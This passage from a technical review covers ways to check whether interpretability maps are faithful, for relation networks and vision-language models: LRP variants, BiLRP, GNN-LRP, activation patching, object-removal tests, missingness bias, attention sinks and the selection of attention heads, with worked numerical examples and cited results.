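A randomisation check on LRP is still worthwhile because earlier work, cited by Arras and colleagues, found that LRP and guided backpropagation can become independent of a network's upper layers. Arras and colleagues reply that in their network, maps score higher when the network is more confident, with LRP reaching 0.90 on the network's most confident answers. This is weak evidence that LRP depends on the upper layers, because a clearly visible target could produce both a confident answer and a better map even if LRP ignored those layers.

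A more direct test would be to reset the weights of *f* in their relation network to random values and score the maps again. If LRP still scored about 0.85, *g* might have already filtered out the other objects, so that even a random *f* depended mainly on the target, or LRP might be ignoring *f*. Removing the target from the image and measuring how much the random network's output changed would help distinguish these explanations.

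### Why a map over objects can't show pairs

All the methods so far produce one value per pixel, and a researcher can add up these values over each object. The resulting map can't show which objects the network compared. Suppose two pairs each contribute 1 to the answer score, and the method splits each contribution equally between that pair's two objects.

| Contributing pairs | Blue | Red | Grey | Orange |
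|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue–red and grey–orange | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Blue–grey and red–orange | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the worked scene, blue–red is the pair that answers "which object is furthest from blue?" Of the two patterns, only the first comes from a network that used this pair, but both give the same map. With six objects, a map reduces 15 pair contributions to six totals, so there are nine independent ways to change the contributions without changing the map.

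In a relation network, a researcher can avoid this by stopping LRP at the sum over pairs, where each pair still has its own relevance. Even then, the network may not have compared the objects in a high-relevance pair, because *g* might use only one of the two cells. In a comparison, the effect of one object depends on the other. Suppose two objects have the values 2 and 3. If the output is their sum, 5, the separate contributions of the two objects account for all of it. If the output is their product, 6, neither object produces any output alone, so all of it comes from the pair.

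### Relevance for pairs: BiLRP

Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, developed a version of LRP, called BiLRP, that assigns relevance to pairs directly. It applies to networks that measure how similar two images are by turning each into a list of features, multiplying matching features together, and adding up the products. BiLRP runs ordinary LRP from each feature *m* down to each image and multiplies the results:

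$$R_{ii'} = \sum_m R_{im}\,R_{i'm}$$

Here *i* is a position in the first image and *i′* a position in the second. Suppose the first image contains objects A and B, the second contains C and D, and two features each have a value of 2 in the first image and 3 in the second. The similarity is 2 × 3 + 2 × 3 = 12. If the first feature comes from A and C and the second from B and D, BiLRP assigns 6 to A–C, 6 to B–D and 0 to the other pairs. If the first feature comes from A and D and the second from B and C, it assigns 6 to A–D, 6 to B–C and 0 to the other pairs. A map that scores each object separately would show 6 for every object in both cases.

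Eberle and colleagues tested BiLRP on a task where they knew the right pairs. They wrote a function that counts matching digits between two six-digit sequences, and trained a network until it reproduced the function almost perfectly. BiLRP recovered the matching pairs better than three simpler methods. This ground truth is firmer than CLEVR-XAI's because the network copies a known function across all its inputs, whereas a network that is only known to answer accurately on a test set could more easily be using shortcuts.

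On photographs, BiLRP revealed matches that a person might not expect. In one case, two pictures each showed a large animal, but the network's similarity score came mainly from a small white calf in one of them. The full output is very large because two images of 128 by 128 pixels have about 268 million pairs of positions, so Eberle and colleagues combined pixels into blocks. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), which also uses BiLRP, shows the output as lines connecting features of the two images.

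BiLRP doesn't directly fit a relation network, because *g* doesn't have to multiply features of the two cells. A more general approach uses second derivatives, which measure how the effect of one input changes when another input changes. *H-Sets* (2026) uses them to find groups of image features that act together in a classifier. But in a relation network built from ReLU layers, the second derivatives with respect to the pixels are zero almost everywhere, for the same reason that the curvature correction failed in the previous section. A researcher would have to replace ReLU with a smooth approximation or measure the effect of larger changes. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) also estimates interactions, in its case between parts of an image and words of a caption.

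### Relevance for paths: GNN-LRP

Some networks combine objects over several steps, so that A affects B and B then affects C. *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (Schnake, Eberle and colleagues, 2020) extends LRP to such cases with GNN-LRP, a method for graph neural networks, in which each node repeatedly receives information from its neighbours. The method assigns relevance to whole paths through the graph by carrying relevance back one layer at a time and, at each layer, keeping only the part that passes through a chosen node.

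Schnake and colleagues tested GNN-LRP by adding nodes to an empty graph in the order that should raise the output fastest according to each method. On a network that classifies artificial graphs, GNN-LRP scored 3.92, against 3.60 for LRP applied to single nodes and 1.39 for a random order. On an image classifier treated as a graph of positions, the scores were 14.04, 13.18 and 7.90. Scoring paths, as GNN-LRP does, worked better than scoring single nodes, but single nodes already gave most of the improvement over a random order. Schnake and colleagues say that adding one node at a time may underestimate methods that find groups of nodes.

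In a graph neural network, the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that searches for the most relevant paths without computing them all. A relation network combines objects only once, so a researcher can list every pair.

Paths are more useful for SARN, where the blue object can affect the answer in two ways. Its cell can enter the reference vector and then be compared with red's cell, as An and colleagues intended, or it can reach *g* directly as one of the cells to be compared. A map over objects adds the two effects together, but GNN-LRP would separate them because it follows one path at a time.

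In the attention map example, the reference vector had 0.70 in its blue channel, all from blue's cell, and 0.10 in its grey channel, all from grey's cell. Any relevance that red's pair passed back to either channel would therefore go to the cell of the object with that colour. This calculation treats the attention weights as fixed, so it shows which objects the answer drew on through the reference vector, but not why the network attended to them.

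## Removing or altering objects and pairs to see whether the answer changes

Activation maps and attribution methods estimate what an answer depends on, while a removal test measures it more directly. The researcher removes a pair, a cell or an object, reruns the rest of the network, and records how the answer changes.

### Removing a pair inside the network

In a relation network, *f* receives only the sum of the pair outputs, *S*. A researcher can therefore remove the pair of cells *i* and *j* by subtracting its output and computing $f(S - g_{ij})$. This gives *f* exactly the input it would have received if the network had skipped that pair. The test also takes little computation, since checking all 625 pairs requires 625 runs of *f* and no further runs of *g* or the convolutional layers.

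Subtracting a pair's output from the sum can mislead, because in training *f* only received sums of 625 outputs. Suppose *g* has one channel and outputs 5 for the pair of cells 6 and 23 (blue and red) and 2 for each of the other 624 pairs. The total is 1,253. If *f* subtracts 1,250, the answer score is 3. Removing the output of a pair of background cells lowers the score to 1, which wrongly suggests that this pair supplied two thirds of the evidence.

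It is safer to replace the output with that of a blank pair:

$$f\big(S - g_{ij} + g_{ij}^{\text{blank}}\big)$$

Here $g_{ij}^{\text{blank}}$ is what *g* outputs for the same question and the same two positions when both cells contain only background. Replacing an empty pair now leaves the score unchanged, and replacing the blue–red pair lowers it from 3 to 0.

Researchers who study language models give similar advice. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that zero has no special meaning as an activation, and consider the average over a dataset only slightly better. They generally recommend activation patching, which means copying the activation from a run on a different input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites an argument that zeros and averages both take a model too far from activations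 that can occur.

In the worked scene, a researcher could swap the colours of the red and orange objects, run the network on the new image, and copy the new outputs for cells 6 and 23 into the original run. The positions and shapes are the same in both images, so any effect on the answer comes from the colour.

SARN needs more care because information about the blue object can reach *g* through both the reference vector and the cells compared with it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe path patching, in which a replacement affects only one chosen later component. A researcher could use this method to blank out cell 6 in the reference vector but keep the cell among those to be compared. For a question about distance, the coordinates attached to cell 6 also have to change, or the reference vector will still contain blue's position.

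### Editing the image

Editing the image tests the whole network, but less precisely. If a shape lies in the windows of four cells, deleting it can change every pair that includes at least one of those cells, or 184 of the 625 pairs.

The table lists edits to the worked scene for the question "what colour is the object furthest from blue?", to which the answer is red.

| Edit | Furthest from blue afterwards | Should the answer change? |
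|---|---|---|
| Delete red | Orange, at 3.16 cells | Yes, to orange |
| Swap the colours of red and orange | The square in cell 23, now orange, at 3.61 | Yes, to orange |
| Move red to cell 17 | Orange, at 3.16 | Yes, to orange |
| Move grey to cell 24 | Grey, at 4.24 | Yes, to grey |
| Move blue to cell 9 | Yellow, at 4.47 | Yes, to yellow |
| Delete yellow | Red, at 3.61 | No |
| Swap the colours of grey and green | Red, at 3.61 | No |
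| Move grey to cell 16 | Red, at 3.61 | No |
| Turn red into a circle | Red, at 3.61 | No |

Deleting the yellow square is the control for deleting the red one, because the squares are the same size and either deletion leaves five shapes. If the answer changes about as often after the control, the network is reacting to the deletion itself. Likewise, moving grey to cell 16 is the control for moving red to cell 17, because both shapes move the same distance.

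After an edit that should change the answer, the researcher should check that the network gives the correct new answer, because an edit that only disrupts its processing may also change the answer. Deleting the blue object is less useful because the question then has no correct answer to check for.

Answering the question requires checking grey's distance. Deleting grey can't show whether the network does this, because the answer stays red either way. If moving grey to cell 24 changes the answer to grey, the network does use grey's distance.

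### Necessary and sufficient pairs

A pair is necessary if replacing its output changes the network's answer from right to wrong. It is sufficient if, after the researcher replaces the outputs of all the pairs being tested, restoring that pair's output alone brings back the right answer. Neither property implies the other, and both depend on what the researcher uses as the replacement.

Redundancy is the main reason they differ. A relation network processes the blue–red pair twice, once in each order, and *f* might need only one of the two outputs. The table compares this case with one in which *f* needs both.

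| Outputs for blue–red | *f* needs either one | *f* needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Both intact | Right answer | Right answer |
| One replaced | Right answer | Wrong answer |
| Both replaced | Wrong answer | Wrong answer |

In the middle column, replacing either output alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Replacing both and then restoring one reveals its role. In the last column, restoring one output after replacing both does not recover the answer, but replacing just one is enough to make the answer wrong. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with OR and AND gates, and recommend choosing whether to replace or restore outputs accordingly.

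In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) compares redundancy to two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if one of the rocks had been missing, but it would be odd to say that neither rock broke it. Mueller advises researchers to test combinations of components, and to activate components as well as remove them. He also notes that causes in a network often add up rather than duplicate each other, in which case removing one component at a time does find them.

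Testing every combination is practical in a relation network, though not in a large model. In the worked scene, a researcher can group the outputs by object pair and replace every possible subset of the 15 pairs, which takes 32,768 runs of the small network *f*.

A relation network also avoids a complication that Mueller describes in language models, where removing one component sometimes causes a backup component to take over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect. In a relation network, *g* computes each pair separately, so replacing one pair's output can't change another's.

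*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends a pattern of interventions rather than a single one. Removing the component being tested should destroy the behaviour, restoring it should bring the behaviour back, and the result should hold on new examples. The paper also recommends control interventions on unrelated parts of the network.

### A relation network that fails after harmless changes

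*Better Set Representations For Relational Reasoning* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2020) tested a relation network by making changes that should not affect its answers. The network was trained on 100,000 Sort-of-CLEVR images, ten times the usual number. It correctly answered 95.1% of relational questions and 91.4% of those about the furthest object, averaged over five training runs.

They rotated the arrangement of shapes in 720 steps of half a degree, keeping each shape upright. Rotation preserves every distance, so the furthest object stays the same. They counted the network as robust on an image only if it answered correctly at all 720 angles.

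The experiment used two sets of images. The first showed one easy arrangement, which the network answered with very high confidence, shifted to 200 positions. The second had 1,000 new images in which the furthest object was at least twice as far away as the next furthest. The network answered over 99% of these correctly before rotation.

| | Relation network | With a set refiner network |
|---|---|---|
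| Furthest-object questions correct | 91.4% | 95.9% |
| Robust on the shifted arrangement | 1.5% | 96.7% |
| Robust on the new easy images | 61.3% | 93.2% |

Huang and colleagues call the relation network "startlingly brittle", but their criterion is strict, since one mistake in 720 counts as failure. If mistakes at different angles were independent, a network that got only 0.6% of the rotated images wrong would pass about 1% of the time. Mistakes probably cluster, because neighbouring angles give nearly identical images, so the true error rate, which the paper doesn't report, may well be higher.

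They explain this by the difference between cells and objects. As a shape moves across the image, the cell that represents it has to change. The convolutional layers can only make this change gradually, so at some positions several cells each represent part of the shape. When Huang and colleagues trained a decoder to redraw images from the network's cells, it sometimes drew two or three blue shapes where there was only one.

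The set refiner network in the last column repeatedly adjusts the vectors until together they match a summary of the whole image. Better accuracy doesn't explain all of the improvement in robustness, because early in training the refined network was already robust on 55% and 84% of the two sets while still less accurate than the finished relation network (93.7% against 95.1%). Each refined vector also draws on that summary, so the gain may not come only from separating the objects properly.

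Expected results on one scene therefore prove little about the maps. The network could pass every edit in the table above and still fail when the scene is rotated by half a degree. *Better Set Representations For Relational Reasoning* describes a network with the same 5×5 grid as the worked scene, so a researcher can repeat the edits at many positions and angles and compare the maps for right and wrong answers.

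### Removal tests over a whole dataset

Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, used object removal to score networks that answer questions about photographs. Most of these networks receive a list of objects found by a detector, so removing an object means dropping it from the list. The dataset, GQA, marks which objects are relevant to each question.

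Each network answers every question three times: with all the objects, with only the relevant ones, and with only irrelevant ones. A question counts as grounded if

$$\text{answer}_{\text{relevant}} = \text{answer}_{\text{all}} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{answer}_{\text{irrelevant}} \neq \text{answer}_{\text{all}}$$

The first condition tests whether the relevant objects are sufficient for the network's answer, correct or not, and the second tests whether the network needs at least some of them to give that answer. The table gives results for five of the networks, in percent.

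| Network | Correct with all objects | Correct with only relevant objects | Correct with only irrelevant objects | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | 59.2 | 58.1 | 44.3 | 22.6 |
| UpDn | 58.0 | 58.5 | 44.3 | 25.4 |
| OSCAR+ | 70.0 | 71.8 | 50.2 | 26.4 |
| UpDn with VisFIS | 60.0 | 63.7 | 43.3 | 32.6 |
| VLR | 57.4 | 61.3 | 36.0 | 36.2 |

The most accurate network, OSCAR+, was grounded on only about a quarter of the questions. VLR did best on grounding. It converts the image into a list of objects, attributes and relations and follows explicit steps to the answer. VisFIS is a training method that rewards a network for using the relevant objects. MAC, Hudson and Manning's network, scored lowest. It takes in the image only through attention, but it can still guess from the question.

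Most failures are on the second condition. On a smaller version of the dataset, UpDn kept its answer for 77.6% of questions when given only the relevant objects, but only 17.5% of questions met both conditions. So for about 60% of questions, it gave the same answer to all three inputs. Testing sufficiency alone would have counted these questions as grounded, even though a network that ignored the image would also pass that test.

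The scores probably understate how much the networks use the relevant objects. On a yes-or-no question, a network that loses its evidence and guesses will often repeat its original answer. Reich and colleagues also acknowledge that the annotations can be incomplete. For a question about the colour of a footballer's jersey, they may mark only one player as relevant and treat teammates in the same jersey as irrelevant.

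The test also supports a limited use of attention maps. In UpDn, the objects with the most attention matched the relevant ones 60.9% of the time on grounded questions and 26.6% on the rest. The objects with the highest Grad-CAM scores matched 10.4% and 8.5% of the time. *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024) cites experiments in which altering the inputs measured importance more faithfully than attention or Grad-CAM.

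### When the edited input is unlike the training data

An edited image may be unlike anything in the training data, so the answer may change because the image is unusual rather than because evidence is missing. Arras and colleagues give this as a reason for scoring maps on unmodified images.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out small squares in photographs and found that a convolutional network soon changed its prediction, even when they covered the least relevant squares first. The network often predicted objects that resemble the pattern of black squares, such as a crossword puzzle. The researchers then removed the regions that four different explanations ranked highest. The predictions changed at about the same rate for all four, although one of the explanations was random, so a removal test in that setting can't distinguish a good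 explanation from a random one.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, sort the existing remedies into three groups:

- **Fill the gap with realistic content.** *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) uses a generative model to paint plausible background over the removed part. Sridhar and colleagues warn that this can introduce artefacts of its own.
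- **Train the network on images with missing parts.** Jain and colleagues found that this largely fixed the problem for convolutional networks. But the retrained network is not the one the researcher set out to explain, an objection Arras and colleagues raise against tests that involve retraining.
- **Use a network that can leave parts out.** A vision transformer receives an image as a set of tokens, so a researcher can drop some of them without putting anything in their place. In the experiments of Jain and colleagues, this network mostly kept its predictions, and its own explanation did better than a random one.

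Sridhar and colleagues add a remedy that needs less computation, leaving the network unchanged and correcting only its outputs. In their example, a network stops detecting a visible brain tumour when they cover irrelevant parts of the scan, because covering pushes its predictions towards "healthy". They fit a linear correction that makes the outputs for covered scans match the original predictions as closely as possible. This can undo a general drift towards one answer, but because it uses only the network's outputs, it can't distinguish whether the prediction for a particular scan changed because the tumour was hidden or because the covering looked odd.

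The objection is weaker for synthetic scenes, because the researcher can draw a new image instead of covering part of the old one. In Sort-of-CLEVR, moving a shape or swapping two colours gives an image that could have appeared in training, but deleting a shape gives one that could not, since every training image has six shapes. In CLEVR, the number of objects varies, so a researcher can usually delete one and still have a normal scene.

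This concern applies more strongly to the grounding scores. The detector found 91 objects per image on average, and only five were relevant, so the relevant-only input is far smaller than anything the networks normally receive. The irrelevant-only input has 62 objects. A useful control would remove the same number of objects while keeping all the relevant ones.

### When the network can answer without the evidence

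A removal test also fails if the rest of the image reveals the answer. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested seven open vision-language models on questions such as whether a photograph contains a baseball glove. For 149 questions whose answer was yes, they hid the object. In a stricter test on 117 questions, they used an image editor to replace the object with something unrelated. The margin in the table is the log probability of "yes" minus that of "no".

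| Change to the image | "Yes" answers, lowest to highest model | Mean margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93–99% | 4.56 |
| Object's pixels blacked out | 67–94% | 2.20 |
| Rectangle around the object blacked out | 44–84% | 1.14 |
| Object replaced | 27–63% | 1.05 |

Without any image, the models' accuracy was close to chance and the mean margin was −0.14. They therefore did use the image, but much of their support for "yes" came from the surroundings. A baseball field makes a glove likely whether or not one is visible. (Blacking out only the object's pixels also leaves its silhouette, which may be enough to recognise it.)

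Even though the answer stayed "yes" when the glove was hidden, the model may have used the glove in the original photograph. It may have used both the glove and the field, either of which was enough, as with the two redundant pairs. Hiding the object usually reduced the margin even when the answer didn't change, so researchers should record scores as well as answers.

Researchers should also choose questions that the network can't answer once the evidence is gone. Sort-of-CLEVR suits this better than photographs because its colours and positions are random, but shortcuts are still possible. A network could ignore blue and name the object furthest from the centre of the image. In the worked scene, this shortcut gives orange instead of red, so the original question already exposes it. Deleting red hides the shortcut, because orange then becomes the correct answer. Moving blue to cell 9 exposes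 it, because the correct answer becomes yellow while the shortcut still gives orange.

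## Reading attention maps in vision-language models

SARN produces one attention map per question, designed only to find the reference object. A vision-language model has no separate stage for this. It usually places the image tokens before the question tokens and passes the whole sequence through many layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which each compute their own weights from every token to the tokens before it. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model that many of these studies use, has 1,024 heads, so it produces 1,024 maps for every word of its answer.

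A head's attention weights add up to one over all tokens, including text, so the image may receive only a small share. A researcher who rescales the image weights to add up to one should also record the original share. Otherwise, a head that puts 2% of its attention on the image can look as decisive as one that puts 90% there.

A patch's token also carries information about other patches. Each of SARN's cells draws on a limited window, but the image encoders of these models generally let every patch draw on every other. The objection about encoders from the earlier debate on attention as explanation therefore applies to these models in full.

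Information about an object can also reach the answer indirectly. While processing the word "blue", a model might find the blue object and store its position in that word's token. The final token could then get the position from that token without attending to the blue object. The final token's attention map would not highlight the blue object, even though the answer depended on it.

### Attention sinks

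Some image tokens draw a lot of attention whatever the text is about. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found that the same irrelevant patches were bright in LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention maps whether the model was processing the word "knife" or "cup". They call these patches visual attention sinks, after the attention sinks in language models.

The sinks' internal vectors have extreme values in a few fixed dimensions, the same ones that are extreme for the marker that opens every text. Kang and colleagues divide a token's largest value in those dimensions by the root mean square of its whole vector and count the token as a sink if the result is at least 20. When they masked the sinks, the model performed about as well as before.

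Sinks can greatly lower a map's accuracy scores. Suppose a head gives 60% of its image attention to a sink, 30% to the blue object and 10% to everything else. If the blue object fills one patch, mass accuracy is 30% and rank accuracy is zero. Dropping the sink raises these scores to 75% and 100%. Researchers should choose which tokens to drop using the internal vectors, as in the test above, rather than by eye.

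Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, use a simpler filter, which replaces a patch's value with the average of its neighbours if the patch is more than ten times as bright as the brightest of them. They explain the isolated bright patches differently, as places that share a texture or an edge with the real evidence. A researcher can check which explanation fits by changing the question, since a sink should stay in the same place. The filter can also erase an object small enough to fit in one patch.

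An object's position also affects how much attention it receives. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) reports that attention in four recent models falls disproportionately on the patches along the image border, so an object near the edge could score well on any question. Scoring the map for a different question about the same image, as for SARN, helps detect both problems.

### Which word to read from

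A researcher has to choose which token's attention to map, and the choice determines which objects the map should be expected to highlight. In the question "Which object is furthest from the blue one?", "furthest" comes before "blue". In most vision-language models, a token receives information only from the tokens before it, so the attention map for "furthest" can't depend on the colour in the question.

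The map read from "blue" is the closest equivalent of SARN's attention map, and its list contains only the blue object. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) takes this approach. It reads attention from the words for an object and its attribute, such as "car" and "yellow", separately for each layer and head. It then compares attention inside the object's region with attention outside it, correcting for the size of both regions so that a large object doesn't score higher just by covering more patches.

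The researcher can also use the attention map of the question's last token, because that token can draw on the whole sentence. This map may cover several objects, so the researcher again has to choose between the short and long lists beforehand.

A third option is to read the map from the position where the model predicts a word of its answer. Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, do this for every word in a caption and found that even a word like "a" can have an informative map. In one example, the map for the "a" in "a horse" already highlighted the horse, which a researcher would have counted as an error if they assumed that "a" refers to nothing in the image. Across 2,984 nouns in captions from six models, hiding the region highlighted for a noun's own article, preposition or numeral lowered the noun's probability more than hiding the regions highlighted for other such words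 in the caption.

Averaging the maps over all the words of an answer avoids having to choose one word, but it mixes maps that highlight different objects. For the answer "the red one is furthest from the blue one", the average could be bright at both the red and blue objects even if no single word's map highlights both.

### Which layer to read from

Different layers of a model attend to different things. Liu and colleagues found that the first layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B spreads its attention almost evenly over the image. Layers 6 to 11 attend mostly to the text, and roughly layers 16 to 26 concentrate on small regions that contain the evidence for the answer.

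One method scores each layer by how well its attention ranks patches inside hand-drawn evidence boxes above the other patches, then keeps the best tenth of the layers. About 100 annotated examples are enough for a stable choice. The best layers differ between models, so a researcher has to repeat the procedure for each model.

Choosing layers whose attention matches the boxes around the evidence in one set of images tends to produce maps that match the boxes in other images too. A good score on new images therefore shows that some layers reliably locate the evidence, but not that the model's answer depends on those layers.

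### A few heads that find the object

Averaging attention maps over heads is simple, but the average can be too noisy to show where an object is. In *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that in each of ten models, the maps from three heads were enough to locate the object a phrase describes.

Their method doesn't use the correct locations to choose the heads. It first keeps only heads that give a substantial share of their attention to the image, at least 24% in LLaVA-1.5-7B. It then measures how compact each map is. Patches above the map's mean value form connected groups, and if group *i* contains a share $p_i$ of these patches, the spatial entropy is

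$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

A single group has an entropy of 0, and two groups of equal size have an entropy of 0.69. For each of 1,000 image-phrase pairs, the method records the ten heads with the lowest entropy. The three heads recorded most often become the model's localisation heads, which the method uses for every later image.

The table shows how often the resulting box overlapped the correct one by at least half, for LLaVA-1.5-13B.

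| How the heads are chosen | Correct boxes |
|---|---|
| Most attention to the image | 23.9% |
| Most compact maps | 31.3% |
| Both criteria, chosen afresh for each image | 67.4% |
| Both criteria, fixed across images | 87.2% |

Compactness alone works so badly because a map can be compact around the wrong thing. Using the same heads for every image helps because a head that forms a compact patch around something irrelevant in one image is unlikely to do so in hundreds of others. Adding more heads doesn't help. Averaged over the ten models, the score on a related task, outlining the object, fell from 67.1 with three heads to 58.9 with five.

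Localisation heads can also show where a model goes wrong. Given the phrase "third from right" and a picture of bananas, the model picked the wrong one, and one localisation head's map covered both the third and fourth bananas. But these experiments test whether the heads find the object, and a model could locate it with some heads and base its answer on others.

### Heads that affect the answer

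Wahba and colleagues choose heads by their effect instead. For each word, they estimate how much its score would fall if a head could no longer attend to certain image tokens. They read this score at the head's own layer, before the later layers have run. Write $A_j$ for the head's attention to token *j*, $G_j$ for how much the word's score changes per unit of extra attention to that token, and *R* for the blocked tokens. The estimate is

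$$\Delta \approx \frac{\sum_{j \in R} A_j\,(G_j - \bar{G})}{1 - \sum_{j \in R} A_j}, \qquad \bar{G} = \sum_k A_k G_k$$

The average $\bar{G}$ covers all tokens, including text. Subtracting it accounts for blocked attention moving to the remaining tokens.

Suppose a head gives 0.5 of its attention to a horse, 0.2 to the background and 0.3 to the text, with gradients of 4, 1 and 1. The weighted average gradient is 2 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 2.5, so blocking the horse lowers the score by 0.5 × (4 − 2.5) / 0.5 = 1.5. If all three gradients were 4, the attention map would be the same, but the average would be 4 and blocking the horse would not change the score.

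WISH applies the estimate to the image tokens that support the word, ranks all the attention heads by score, and keeps those above the point where the scores level off. For the word "sheep" in one LLaVA-1.5 caption, it kept 71 of the 1,024 heads. The final heat map combines the gradients of these heads, so it isn't strictly an attention map.

To test the selection, Wahba and colleagues blocked the chosen heads from attending to the image and measured how much the word's probability fell. On photographs from the PASCAL VOC dataset, the average drop in log probability was 0.21 to 0.88, depending on the model, equivalent to a 19% to 59% drop in probability. Blocking the same number of random heads changed the log probability by at most 0.04.

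They also tried choosing heads by their total attention to the image, by how compact their maps were, and by how well their maps matched the object's true outline. The heads chosen by each of these methods had, on average, at most 37% of the effect of WISH's heads. WISH had an advantage because it selects heads by an estimate of nearly the same effect that the test measures. But this doesn't explain why heads whose maps matched the object's outline had so much less influence.

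Well-localised heads can still affect a model's answers. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) selected heads by their attention to the correct region and found that masking them impaired the models' answers, including on counting and spatial questions. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) selected heads by their effect on the answer and found that fewer than about one in a hundred were needed for questions about direction. A map from a localisation head is therefore a reasonable starting point, but the researcher has to mask the head to find out whether the answer depends on it.

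### Sharp maps and correct answers

People often trust an answer more when the attention map is sharply focused. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested whether this trust is justified, using three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They averaged each layer's attention over its heads and the words of the answer, then measured how spread out the resulting map was and how many separate clusters it formed.

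Over 3,090 questions, the correlation between the number of clusters and whether the answer was correct was 0.001, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.034 to 0.036. For the spread of the attention, it was −0.012. (The study also exists in a second version, *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026), with the same figures, so the two are not independent results.)

Both measures describe how sharp a map is, not which objects it covers. In the worked scene, a map with half its weight on blue and half on red has two clusters, and a map with all its weight on grey has one. The grey map is sharper, but the blue and red map covers the required pair on the short list for "furthest from blue".

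The best number of clusters also depends on the question. The 3,090 questions included 1,000 about whether an object was present, 1,000 about counting and 1,000 about spatial relations. A good map might have one cluster for a presence question, several for a counting question and two for a spatial question. Pooling the three types of question could hide a relationship that exists within each type.

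Mann and colleagues also used features of the attention maps to train classifiers to predict whether an answer was correct. Most did little better than chance, with 52% to 55% accuracy. One that used all 32 layers of a model reached an AUROC of 0.725, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used the model's internal vectors at a single layer reached 0.956. The attention maps therefore contain some information about correctness, but a person won't find it by looking for a sharp focus.

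Masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 in PaliGemma. Attention can therefore identify patches that matter, even though its sharpness does not predict whether the answer is right. However, these drops are relative to the unmasked image, and masking any 30% of patches is likely to lower accuracy somewhat.

### The right region and the wrong answer

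Attention to the right object doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. Liu and colleagues found that in the deeper layers, patches inside the evidence boxes received far more attention than other patches, whether the models answered correctly or not. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes similar failures, in which the model attends to the right region but gives it the wrong attribute in its text.

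Liu and colleagues suggest that expectations from text sometimes override the image in the models. In one example, a model connected the brand name "logitech" with the phrase "nano receiver", probably because they often appear together in its training text. The attention map correctly located the evidence but couldn't show what the model had taken from that region.

Researchers used attention maps to find the image regions that the chosen layers had attended to, highlighted those regions and asked the model the same question again. This improved accuracy in four families of models without any retraining, which supports the claim that the regions contained useful evidence. The improvement is weaker support for the claim that the original answers depended on those regions, because the highlighted image is a new input.

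### Deleting the attended region

*AnswerMap* (2026) tests that dependence by dividing each map into an 8×8 grid, greying out the eight highest cells, and counting how many of the model's correct answers change. The main tests use Qwen3-VL-4B, a recent open model, on GQA and on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs.

For comparison, the paper introduces a map that doesn't use attention. The method cuts the image into eight rows and eight columns, shows the model each strip alone, and asks whether the strip contains what the question is about. Each cell's value is the probability of "yes" for its row multiplied by the probability of "yes" for its column. This takes 16 runs of the model and needs only its output probabilities, so it also works on closed models.

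*Decompose, Look, and Reason* (Zhu, Cheng and Zhao, 2026) reports a much better result for attention, but from a component trained for the purpose. The system writes down what it needs to check, and a small attention network, the visual grounder, searches the image for it. The grounder returns vectors that the language model uses to continue reasoning. Training rewarded the grounder when its attention resembled a reference map from another model and the final answer was correct.

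On V* Bench, which tests fine visual details and relative positions, masking the regions with the most grounder attention lowered accuracy by 47.3 points, from 83.8% to 36.5%. Masking the same number of random regions lowered it by 6.1 points. Dividing these losses by the original accuracy, to compare them with AnswerMap's figures, shows that at least 56% of the originally correct answers changed with the first mask and at least 7% with the second.

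| Map | Questions | Correct answers changed | With a random region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, best layer | GQA | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| Attention weighted by gradients | GQA | 17.1% | 4.5% |
| AnswerMap | GQA | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Attention, best layer | TextVQA | 18.8% | 8.2% |
| Attention weighted by gradients | TextVQA | 36.8% | 8.2% |
| AnswerMap | TextVQA | 53.4% | 8.2% |
| Trained visual grounder | V* Bench | at least 56% | at least 7% |

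On GQA, deleting the most attended region did no more damage than deleting a random one. The gap between 3.0% and 4.5% is about 12 answers out of 800, so the result is better read as "no better than random" than as "worse than random".

### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers extract the map. AnswerMap chose the best of 36 layers but didn't look for individual heads, and it attributes the poor result for raw attention to attention sinks. The centre of the attention map barely moved when the query changed. The gradient-weighted map in the table uses the same attention weights but also takes into account their effect on the output, and on GQA it changed more than five times as many answers. The attention layers therefore carry information about which regions matter, but the raw weights of a whole layer mostly don't show it.

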